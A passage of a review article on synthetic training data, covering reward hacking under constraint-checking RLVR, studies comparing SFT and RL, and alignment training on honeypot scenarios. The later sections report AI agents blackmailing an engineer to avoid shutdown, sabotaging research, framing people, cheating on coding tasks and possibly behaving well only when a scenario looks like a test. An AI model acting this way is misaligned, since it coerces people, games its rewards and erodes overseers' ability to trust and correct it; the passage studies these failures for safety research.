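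*Less is Enough* also reports a link between feature coverage and scores outside constraint training. Together with the string-rewriting results, this makes a reasonable case for variety, as long as developers measure variety by kinds of instruction and not just wordings. It is still unknown how many kinds are enough for ordinary requests.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A program that counts words does not check whether they answer the question. If a user asks for an account of the Orrin Bridge that mentions "flood" three times, the answer "flood flood flood" passes. A model trained only on the results of such checks can learn to produce answers like this, a failure known as reward hacking.

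In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, under constraints that included a minimum length, required words and highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and ignored the question. In a wider comparison, GPT-4.1 rated answers without regard to the constraints and gave lower scores to those written after RLVR than to those written before it. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

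The team's remedy was to add a reward model's score for the whole answer. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

> V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7
>
> V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
>
> V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is about the average score the reward model gives. With this change, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30, compared with 44.6 with the checks alone. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the model as slightly worse at following instructions, yet it lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. It trained for only 1,100 steps, which may explain part of the loss. It is also possible that much of the original gain came from the model neglecting the task.

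T-Tech's developers ran into the same problem when checks were the only reward, as their model learned to write minimal, empty answers that passed. They then penalized any answer that passed the checks but got a lower reward-model score than the average for a stronger model's answers to the same prompt. Setting the threshold for each prompt is a sensible refinement, because a fixed threshold treats easy and difficult requests alike.

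### Constraint training and mathematics

Training on constraints can also change how a model handles requests that have none. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on IFTrain with RLVR, then tested them on competition mathematics. The models became less likely to find a correct answer in either 4 or 32 attempts. They had stopped working through problems step by step and increasingly began with the answer, and "Answer" became the most likely first word.

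When the researchers forced the trained models to begin in the old way, the models answered more problems correctly at least once in 32 attempts. This suggests that they could still do much of the mathematics but no longer started in a way that led to it. In another experiment, the researchers used 50 correct solutions to teach a model to open with step-by-step reasoning, and then gave it the constraint training. This delayed the change, but after 100 steps every model in that experiment began with the answer.

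Wei and colleagues argue that such training also makes mathematics harder to learn afterwards. In their form of RLVR, the model learns by comparing its answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong. When they switched a constraint-trained model to mathematics, the share of problems with mixed results fell from 33.6% to 1.6% in 20 steps. However, the share with only wrong answers also fell, from 65.6% to 50.8%, while the share with only right answers rose to 47.7%. The model had apparently learned to solve most of the mixed problems reliably, which is the purpose of the training. It is more worrying that the model still never solved about half of the problems.

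Wei and colleagues got more favourable results in a separate set of longer runs. They used two tests that combine mathematics with constraints, MathIF and ReasonIF, and counted how often Qwen3-8B-Base solved the problem and followed the constraints in the same response.

| Test and training | Correct answer | Constraints met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, before RLVR | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
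| MathIF, after mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| MathIF, after constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |
| ReasonIF, before RLVR | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| ReasonIF, after mathematics | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| ReasonIF, after constraints | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that the improvements carry over only partly to the combined score in the last column. But that score is close to the product of the other two columns, which after constraint training is 16.2% on MathIF and 17.1% on ReasonIF. If meeting the constraints usually made the mathematics wrong in the same response, the combined score would be well below these values. Constraint training also raised the combined score more than mathematics training did. Each training setup was run only once, so small differences mean little.

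### Constraints on part of a response

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tried to make the evaluation cover the task itself. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model writes a document from a topic and usually an outline, and each constraint applies to a single section. For example, the section on a championship's history must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain the event's origins. A program checks the first two requirements, while a language model judges the third. The judge is imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human ratings.

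The strongest models do well on these section-level constraints, with GPT-5.5 averaging 0.96 and Kimi K3 0.95. Their averages fall to 0.71 and 0.84 when the constraints apply to the whole response, although those prompts contain far fewer constraints. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, shows the opposite pattern, averaging 0.59 on section-level constraints and 0.71 on whole-response constraints.

Goldstein and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on IFTrain and, separately, on their own training set, LIFT-Train. With IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum by step 180, while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. Some answers contained only the words the constraints required. By step 390, the median was 18 words. Answers didn't collapse like this with LIFT-Train, even in a version without outlines, where every constraint covers the whole response. LIFT-Train's topics also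 differed from IFTrain's, so the content requirements may not account for the whole difference.

The table gives scores before training and the change in points after 180 steps. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench contain more varied instructions, and neither training set is modeled on them.

| Benchmark | Before training | Change with IFTrain | Change with LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
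| IFBench | 27.0 | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

The IFBench gain with IFTrain is similar to what Pyatkin and colleagues found for an instruction-tuned model of the same size, but it didn't extend to the broader tests. Goldstein and colleagues stress that LIFT-Train avoided IFTrain's losses, but its gains were almost as narrow. It added 39.9 points on a benchmark from the same generator and about one point or less everywhere else. Including the task in the reward seems to have kept the answers meaningful without teaching a general ability to follow new kinds of instruction.

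Transfer between the two scopes was stronger. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 60.4 on whole-response constraints before training and 80.5 after training only on section-level ones. Training on a mixture of both, with the same total amount of data, raised the score to 89.6. Training only on whole-response constraints raised the section-level score from 69.1 to 79.8, and training on the mixture raised it to 91.9. Because the mixture included the scope being tested, these results show that it helps to cover both scopes in training, but not whether that variety would help with a third.

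## Worked solutions and new reasoning problems

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem as easily as it can count words, so worked solutions are also easy to produce as synthetic instruction data. The developer collects problems with known answers and has a strong model, the teacher, write a solution to each. A program discards every solution whose final answer is wrong, and the developer fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, on the rest.

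Many of these solutions contain a long chain of thought, in which the teacher tries an approach, backtracks to correct mistakes and checks the result before writing up the answer. To build one such dataset, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B to solve 20,480 problems in responses of up to 16,384 tokens. A program checked only the final answers, so SFT trains the student to copy any faulty steps along with the sound ones.

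In worked solutions, the surface pattern is the form of a solution without the reasoning that justifies it. A student model may learn to write "let me check that" without checking anything, to write at great length because its teacher did, or to apply a theorem whenever a certain word appears.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, tested for this last habit. They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applied to a triangle and varied one of its angles. The theorem requires a 90-degree angle, but the models leaned towards "yes" at other angles too when the question contained the misleading words "right angle". When asked to find the right angles in a drawing of a circle and a tangent, the models relied on the words "tangent" and "circle" and often picked the wrong angles. The models made this mistake before any extra training, and SFT on ordinary problems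 and solutions made it worse.

### The claim that SFT memorises

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind most of the constraint training, needs no teacher, because the model learns from its own attempts. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the score

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

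If two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. SFT trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote, whereas RLVR only changes the probability of text that the model already produces.

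Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules could be changed between training and testing. In the card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test with changed rules. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is then tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always states the rule that applies, so the model has all the information it needs.

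Each task came in a text version and an image version. The team first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT so that it would answer in the required format. They then trained one copy of that checkpoint with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of games won or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
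|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The direction is the same in all four rows. Chu and colleagues also tested the models on different images with the rules unchanged. After training on black cards, the success rate on red ones rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. After training on New York streets, the success rate on routes in cities around the world rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. The test on city routes has only 18 routes, so these percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 successes. The RL gain of 11 routes is still large, but the SFT loss is only one route.

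RL's gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model try again after a message from the checking program. With one attempt per problem, RL raised the score under the new rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts. The wording of the test may also have hurt the models. In the paper's example of a prompt with the new rule, the task description gives the new values, but the output format still includes the old rule that face cards count as 10. If the actual test prompts contained the same contradiction, a model that used the old values was partly following instructions. The contradiction would not explain the collapse in navigation.

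Every RL run without SFT also failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not score. One navigation model had so much SFT that it chose fewer than 1% of steps correctly under the new rule, and RL could not fix this.

To test whether the data was the cause, Chu and colleagues repeated the SFT on card games that included failed attempts and the program's messages. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself. But although the attempts were more varied, the value of the face cards apparently stayed the same in every prompt.

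### When the prompt never changes

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the constant rule was the real problem. If every training prompt says that face cards count as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly in training. They tested this with the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the model learned to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the test prompts gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

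Lin and colleagues built a cue-conflict test to see what the models had learned. The prompt stated the new rule, but the program scored the answer by the old one. A Qwen model trained on Sokoban moves without reasoning solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none with renamed moves. When the program accepted the old names, the model solved 93% of the renamed puzzles, so it could still do the task but was using the old names. Early in training, the models had mostly used the new names correctly, but they lost this ability as SFT continued.

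To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the rule during training. Each Sokoban example named the moves with four random words, which the prompt explained. In the card game, the face values differed from prompt to prompt. They also trained on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives their card-game results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Training rule (10) | All face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | New rule stated, old rule scored |
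|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 0% |

The results in Lin and colleagues' table only partly support their claim that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. The earlier study tested models on cards with changed values of 11, 12 and 13. On that test, varied rules alone raised the score from 0% to 6%, while worked reasoning alone raised it to 86%. Varied rules taught the model to read the instruction, but it also had to calculate with numbers it had not seen on cards before, and training on answers without reasoning helped little with that.

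In Sokoban, however, varied names helped more than worked reasoning when the moves had random symbols. The Qwen model solved 84% of these puzzles after training on varied names and 22% after training on worked reasoning with fixed names. It solved all of them after training on both, compared with 55% after RL. The combination was also best on a larger grid with two boxes, where the model solved 40% of puzzles, compared with 10% after RL.

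The finding that SFT beat RL needs some qualification. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had first trained on each task with RL, so the SFT models were learning from RL's results. The team also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on these same tests. With Llama in Sokoban, RL solved only 43% of puzzles even with the original names, which makes it a weak baseline there.

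### Length of training, quality of data and strength of the model

The next reply was about general reasoning rather than games. Ren and colleagues trained base models on 20,480 mathematics solutions and tested them on science, coding, instruction following and other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved a lot at mathematics but little elsewhere, and had become worse at following instructions. This result matched the earlier findings against SFT.

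They then kept training for eight passes. Scores on several of the other subjects fell at first, then recovered and finally rose above the base model's. Response length jumped early, when the model kept returning to unproductive ideas, and shrank as accuracy recovered. The student apparently learned to imitate long reasoning before it could use it well.

With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000 on most tests, contrary to what a simple account of memorisation would predict. On GPQA, the scores were 59.9% and 46.8% respectively. Clear signs of overfitting appeared only with 16 passes at a learning rate that never decreased, and were strongest when that rate was twice the usual one.

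The content of the solutions mattered as much as the schedule. The table compares four training sets for Qwen3-14B, each with about 20,000 examples. Countdown is an arithmetic game, similar to the card game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
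| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, long reasoning removed | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems, solutions by people | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The Countdown result is the most striking, because training on a game with no algebra or geometry nearly tripled the score on a mathematics competition. Ren and colleagues think the student learned procedures such as trying an approach, going back and checking. It may equally have learned when to use procedures it already had from pretraining. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that is weaker at mathematics, gained less than a point on AIME from the same games, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

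The human solutions were short and often skipped steps, and Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to their low quality. But those solutions also differed in style from anything a Qwen model would write, while the other sets came from a larger Qwen model. Given GRAPE's results with responses to which a base model assigns high probability, familiarity could account for some of the difference.

Smaller student models gained less from the same training. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved moderately, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing or got worse, even at mathematics, and its responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the wordiness without learning the reasoning.

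Training on solutions with long reasoning also made all three models tested more willing to answer harmful requests, much more so than training on the same solutions with the long reasoning removed. The team's automatic count found several signs of rationalizing compliance, such as calling the request educational, in 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to such requests after training with long reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% for the base model.

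### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

Comparisons of RL and SFT often give both methods the same problems but very different amounts of text. RL may use eight attempts at each problem, right and wrong, while SFT uses one correct solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much this difference matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and testing it on 12 other kinds of reasoning, such as planning and science. RL raised the model's average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8.

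The solutions used for SFT came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. With one solution per problem, SFT on either source brought mathematics scores close to or above RL's but left the other reasoning scores below RL's. Solutions from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of 70% from the former and 30% from the latter worked better than either source alone.

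The team then enlarged the SFT data in steps.

| What the SFT data matched | Size of the SFT dataset | Other reasoning, compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | About 15,000 | Clearly lower |
| Number of correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly lower |
| Number of all attempts, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
| All attempts, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Higher |

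The third row is surprising, since about 98,000 of those solutions end in a wrong answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them still contain useful steps. They also had a language model label the methods used in the solutions and found that larger sets included more rare methods. The trained models used these methods more often on new kinds of problem. That fits their explanation, although larger sets also differ in other ways.

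Answer format may explain some of the gap in this study. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7% and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the scoring program usually could not find an answer in the expected form, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model reasoned. Counting the responses that contained a readable answer would show how much this affected the average.

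### What students copy from their teachers

Student models trained on correct solutions to the same problems can turn out very different depending on which teacher model wrote the solutions. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct final answers. They trained four student models on each set and averaged their scores over five mathematics tests.

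| Student | Trained on R1's solutions | Trained on gpt-oss's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students learned to predict R1's solutions much better than gpt-oss's, with training loss falling to 0.2–0.3 per token compared with about 0.6. If these losses are in nats, the students gave a typical token a probability of about 0.78 in R1's text and 0.55 in gpt-oss's. But the average loss mostly reflects easy tokens. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted about three quarters of the tokens in R1's solutions almost perfectly. The difficult tokens were words that mark a turn in the argument, and they remained about equally hard to predict in both sets. R1's text had a lower loss because it contained more filler around those words.

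R1 and gpt-oss differed in the turns their solutions took. R1's difficult words included "perhaps" and "another", while those of gpt-oss included "thus" and "check". A language model's labels for each step showed that R1's solutions jumped more often to a new idea without following up the last one. Student models trained on them did the same and got stuck in side branches. Neither longer training nor a higher limit on answer length closed the gap.

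Two further experiments support this account. Li and colleagues first deleted random steps from the solutions and retrained the students. Students of gpt-oss got much worse, but students of R1 declined little and sometimes improved, so many of R1's steps were evidently unnecessary. The team then removed the R1 solutions that branched most. Students trained on the remaining solutions gained up to 5.5 points on one competition test and an average of 3.6 points over all five. For most students, that is less than the gap between the teachers, and it is far less than Llama's gap of 21 points, so branching is probably one cause among several. The study shows that students copy a teacher's way of working and that this affects their performance on new problems. However, all five tests are mathematics, like the training data, and the study does not test a change of subject or rules.

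Peng and colleagues tried to keep the structure of solutions out of the training data. They extracted theorems from the training problems and described each one with its conditions, counterexamples, and the role of each object in it, such as the base and height of a triangle. Other training examples showed how to combine several theorems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Theorem training |
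|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

Theorem training also beat ordinary SFT on nearly all the other mathematics tests, although the smaller Llama model scored higher on LiveBench with ordinary SFT (45.4%) than with theorem training (42.4%). On GSM1K, which needs basic arithmetic and few theorems, the gain over the untrained models was only one or two points.

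Both datasets come from the same problems, so Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as strictly controlled. But the theorem data states conditions and counterexamples that an ordinary solution leaves unstated, so it contains more information and also arranges it differently. The results make a good case for teaching when a rule applies, but they do not show that the students now check those conditions. Showing that would require repeating the misleading "right angle" test after theorem training.

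### Wrong solutions before reinforcement learning

Copied mistakes may matter less when developers use SFT only as preparation for RL, as many do. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a program to insert errors into correct solutions to GSM8K problems, such as a wrong operation or a forgotten step, and carry each error through to the end. They made 361 versions of the training data, varying the types and proportions of errors, trained OLMo-2-1B on each, and then applied the same RL to every model. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

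After SFT alone, average accuracy fell from 43.61% with correct data to 13.80% when every solution contained an error. After RL, average accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst model finished only 1.83 points below the one that started from correct data.

Across all the versions, accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after RL (between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on the number of attempts). The recovery itself is a stronger finding than this low correlation, because nearly all the models finished within a couple of points of each other, leaving little difference to predict.

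The model needed some SFT, because RL alone reached only 35.00%. But eight three-line examples were enough, even when they contained wrong sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. After RL, the model that had seen those eight wrong sums scored 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for the model trained on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of a solution and RL teaches the reasoning. Form also affects the score directly, because the program accepts only answers in an exact layout.

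Preparation with eight correct sums led to 60.93%, more than eight points below the result with eight wrong ones. Wrong arithmetic has no obvious advantage as preparation, so chance may account for much of such differences. The study covers one small model and uses one set of easy problems for both RL and testing. It doesn't show whether a model that recovers on GSM8K would also cope with new rules or subjects. RL has limits, since Chu and colleagues could not rescue a navigation model with it.

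### How much belongs to the method

The experiment by Chu and colleagues gives the best evidence for an effect of the training method, because both copies of the model began at the same checkpoint and were trained under the same fixed rules. This narrow training lowered scores under SFT but not under RL. In text navigation, RL finished 90.5 points above SFT because SFT lost 79.5 points from the starting score and RL gained 11.0. In the other three rows of that table, SFT's loss makes up between 65% and 78% of the gap. Most of what the study calls generalisation is therefore RL preserving the model's existing ability to follow a rule stated in the prompt.

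Better data can prevent most of that loss. When the training data had varied rules and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on nearly all of Lin and colleagues' tests, with no change to the loss function. When the data has worked reasoning but fixed prompts, neither method is consistently better. In Sokoban, the Qwen model did better with RL when random symbols replaced the moves (55% against 22%), but better with SFT when numbers replaced them (80% against 69%).

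RL still matters as a source of good data. The reasoning that Lin and colleagues used, and most of the data in Hou and colleagues' best mixture, came from models trained with RL. SFT could pass on solutions found through RL, but these studies do not show that SFT alone would have produced them. A cleaner test would train models with each method on both fixed and varied prompts, starting from the same checkpoint and using no solutions from an RL-trained teacher.

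Other work focuses on abilities the model had before training. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Huan and colleagues in which SFT on mathematics often harmed performance on tasks that need no reasoning, and one by Shenfeld and colleagues in which SFT caused more forgetting than RL and moved the model further from its starting point. Ren and colleagues started from base models to focus on new skills. These results can all be right, because a model can gain one skill and lose another in the same training. After InternLM2.5-20B trained on Ren and colleagues' mathematics solutions, its GPQA score rose from 20.9% to 41.4%, while its IFEval score fell from 51.1% to 46.9%.

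## Alignment training on synthetic scenarios

A program can check an answer in a card game more easily than it can check whether a model has behaved well. To teach good conduct, developers therefore write scenarios in which a model could behave badly, collect responses in which it doesn't, and train the model on those responses. This is one form of alignment training, which aims to make a model's conduct match its developer's intentions. Models often write the scenarios too, usually from a description of the behaviour that worries the developer rather than from a source text, as in document-grounded generation.

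Researchers use the term "honeypot" for a scenario that gives a model a tempting opportunity for misconduct to see whether the model takes it. For example, an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as email and code, runs the tolls on the Orrin Bridge and has instructions to keep traffic moving above all else. It learns from its inbox that the bridge company will replace it on Friday, and that the manager in charge is hiding gambling debts. The agent could threaten to expose him.

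A generator can produce thousands of honeypot scenarios, set anywhere from hospitals to ferry companies, in which the model always has a strong goal, is about to be replaced and knows a secret it could use as leverage. A model trained on them may learn not to coerce people. But it may instead learn only to leave the secret alone when those three conditions occur together, or to behave well when a scenario is neat enough to look like a test. Testing it on new scenarios from the same generator won't distinguish these outcomes. A different kind of scenario can expose the narrow rule about secrets, but if it still looks like a test, it may not show whether the model behaves well only in tests.

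### Reward models and unintended personas

The reward models that Clymer and colleagues tested in 2023 showed an early form of this problem. They sorted their 69 distribution shifts into two groups. "Extreme" shifts changed the subject, difficulty or language without being designed to mislead the model. "Probing" shifts separated instruction-following from qualities that usually accompany it, such as helpfulness or accuracy.

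The table shows a few results for reward models built on LLaMA-30B. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The last column shows accuracy after training on examples like those in the test.

| Training examples | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy after training for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 13% | 100% |
| Python programming | Instructions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
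| Python programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Pattern puzzles | One test of sycophancy (pandering to the user) | 94% | 97% |

The models could learn to judge all four kinds of example, so a simple lack of ability does not explain the low scores. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

Some failures involved an obvious surface cue, such as response length. In one training set the better response was always the shorter one, but in the matching test it was always the longer one. Judging by the published scores, a reward model tuned in the usual way chose the wrong response almost every time. Replacing 10% of the training examples with ones from the test's distribution did not fix this. For most other shifts on which Clymer and colleagues tried this, six such examples among 650 were enough to change the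 result completely.

Other failures had no such cue. Nothing in ordinary instruction pairs rewards accepting a bribe or repeating a popular misconception. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to favour a persona familiar from pretraining. In nearly every training example, the response that follows the instruction is also the one that reads like an agreeable person on the internet, so a reward model cannot learn the difference from these examples. A developer can find a surface cue by counting words or labels, but those counts may look normal when a model has learned an unintended persona.

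To test whether reward models favor predictable text, Clymer and colleagues built a baseline that always picks the response the untuned model finds more predictable. The tuned reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of test examples and chose the correct response on 66%. Predictability could be a surface cue learned in training, where the better response was usually the more predictable one. But in that case the models should have relied on it most after training on data where it worked best, and that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). The alternative explanation is that features common in pretraining text are more salient to the model, but the researchers consider their evidence for this weak too. They also caution that results for reward models may not hold for models that generate text.

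Later research has found signs of personas in language models. In their work on insecure code, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the spread of misconduct as a change in the persona the model adopts. Anthropic researchers found another sign when they changed the AI's name in a test.

### From chat to agentic tasks

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its attempts to fix the problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) is the longer technical version.

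The researchers considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that mostly answered people, but not for agents that send emails and run code. A model may know that blackmail is wrong and say so in a chat, yet resort to it when the situation changes and it is the one acting.

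Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in situations the training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect. It may treat the honeypot as the start of a dramatic story about an AI and continue the story. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped the Claude character more than the model as a whole. The name could also be a surface cue, since it presumably appeared alongside good conduct in much of the training data.

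In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar gap. Their model had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved more widely. After safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. That safety training also used reinforcement learning, so the study is not direct evidence about supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples. As in the other cases, though, the training covered a narrow range of situations.

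Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning prompts in which users make harmful requests and left the users' messages unchanged. They added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request, along with more varied system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). Mixing in these prompts made the model improve somewhat faster on honeypots. The model may have learned to treat the absence of tools as a cue for when safe behaviour applied, and the new prompts may have weakened that cue. However, the system prompts changed at the same time, and some of them included arguments that the harmful request was acceptable, so the tools may account for only part of the improvement.

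### Training on near copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on honeypots. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests but different details. The team sampled responses, kept about 10,000 in which the assistant did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them, a total of 30 million tokens. This lowered the average rate of misconduct on three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

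For the next version, they added instructions to the system prompt while sampling the responses, then deleted them before training. The best set of instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still did not take the bait, but spent more of the response explaining its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

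| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Synthetic honeypots, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Synthetic honeypots, good conduct with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

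Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The number of examples doesn't explain the improvement, because the results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. But the added instructions also named particular values, which may have appeared in the responses. In the published pair of responses, even the one sampled without added instructions discusses the dilemma and gives integrity as a reason to reject sabotage. The difference between 15% and 3% may therefore come from stating the right principles more clearly, as well as from reasoning about them.

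"Reasoning" here means an explanation in the visible response. These datasets included no separate private reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the explanation causes the behavior. A model may have learned to write a conscientious explanation, which then made blackmail an unlikely continuation. That would still be useful, but it would depend on the model also writing the explanation in real situations.

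Good results on the honeypots did not carry over to Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader set of simulated situations that the training had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on synthetic honeypots. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A learned shortcut would produce this pattern, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the comparison between versions of Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

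### Advising a user instead of acting

The last row of the table comes from a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automatic defences should be able to do without human approval. The current limit is 10% of network capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The assistant declines to set a new limit, suggests separate rules for reversible and risky measures, and recommends bringing the people responsible into the decision.

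The guide for these answers was Claude's constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe it as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for the model's values and behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data in stages:

1. It drew up principles from the constitution and invented a situation to test each one.
2. It wrote a user's message, then revised it to remove unnatural habits, such as users who introduce themselves by name.
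3. It drafted an answer with extra instructions that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
4. A new instance read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

This dataset matched the largest honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the rate fell to zero, but their detailed results imply about 1%. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment, ahead of both honeypot models. This result matters more because neither kind of training data closely resembled the assessment.

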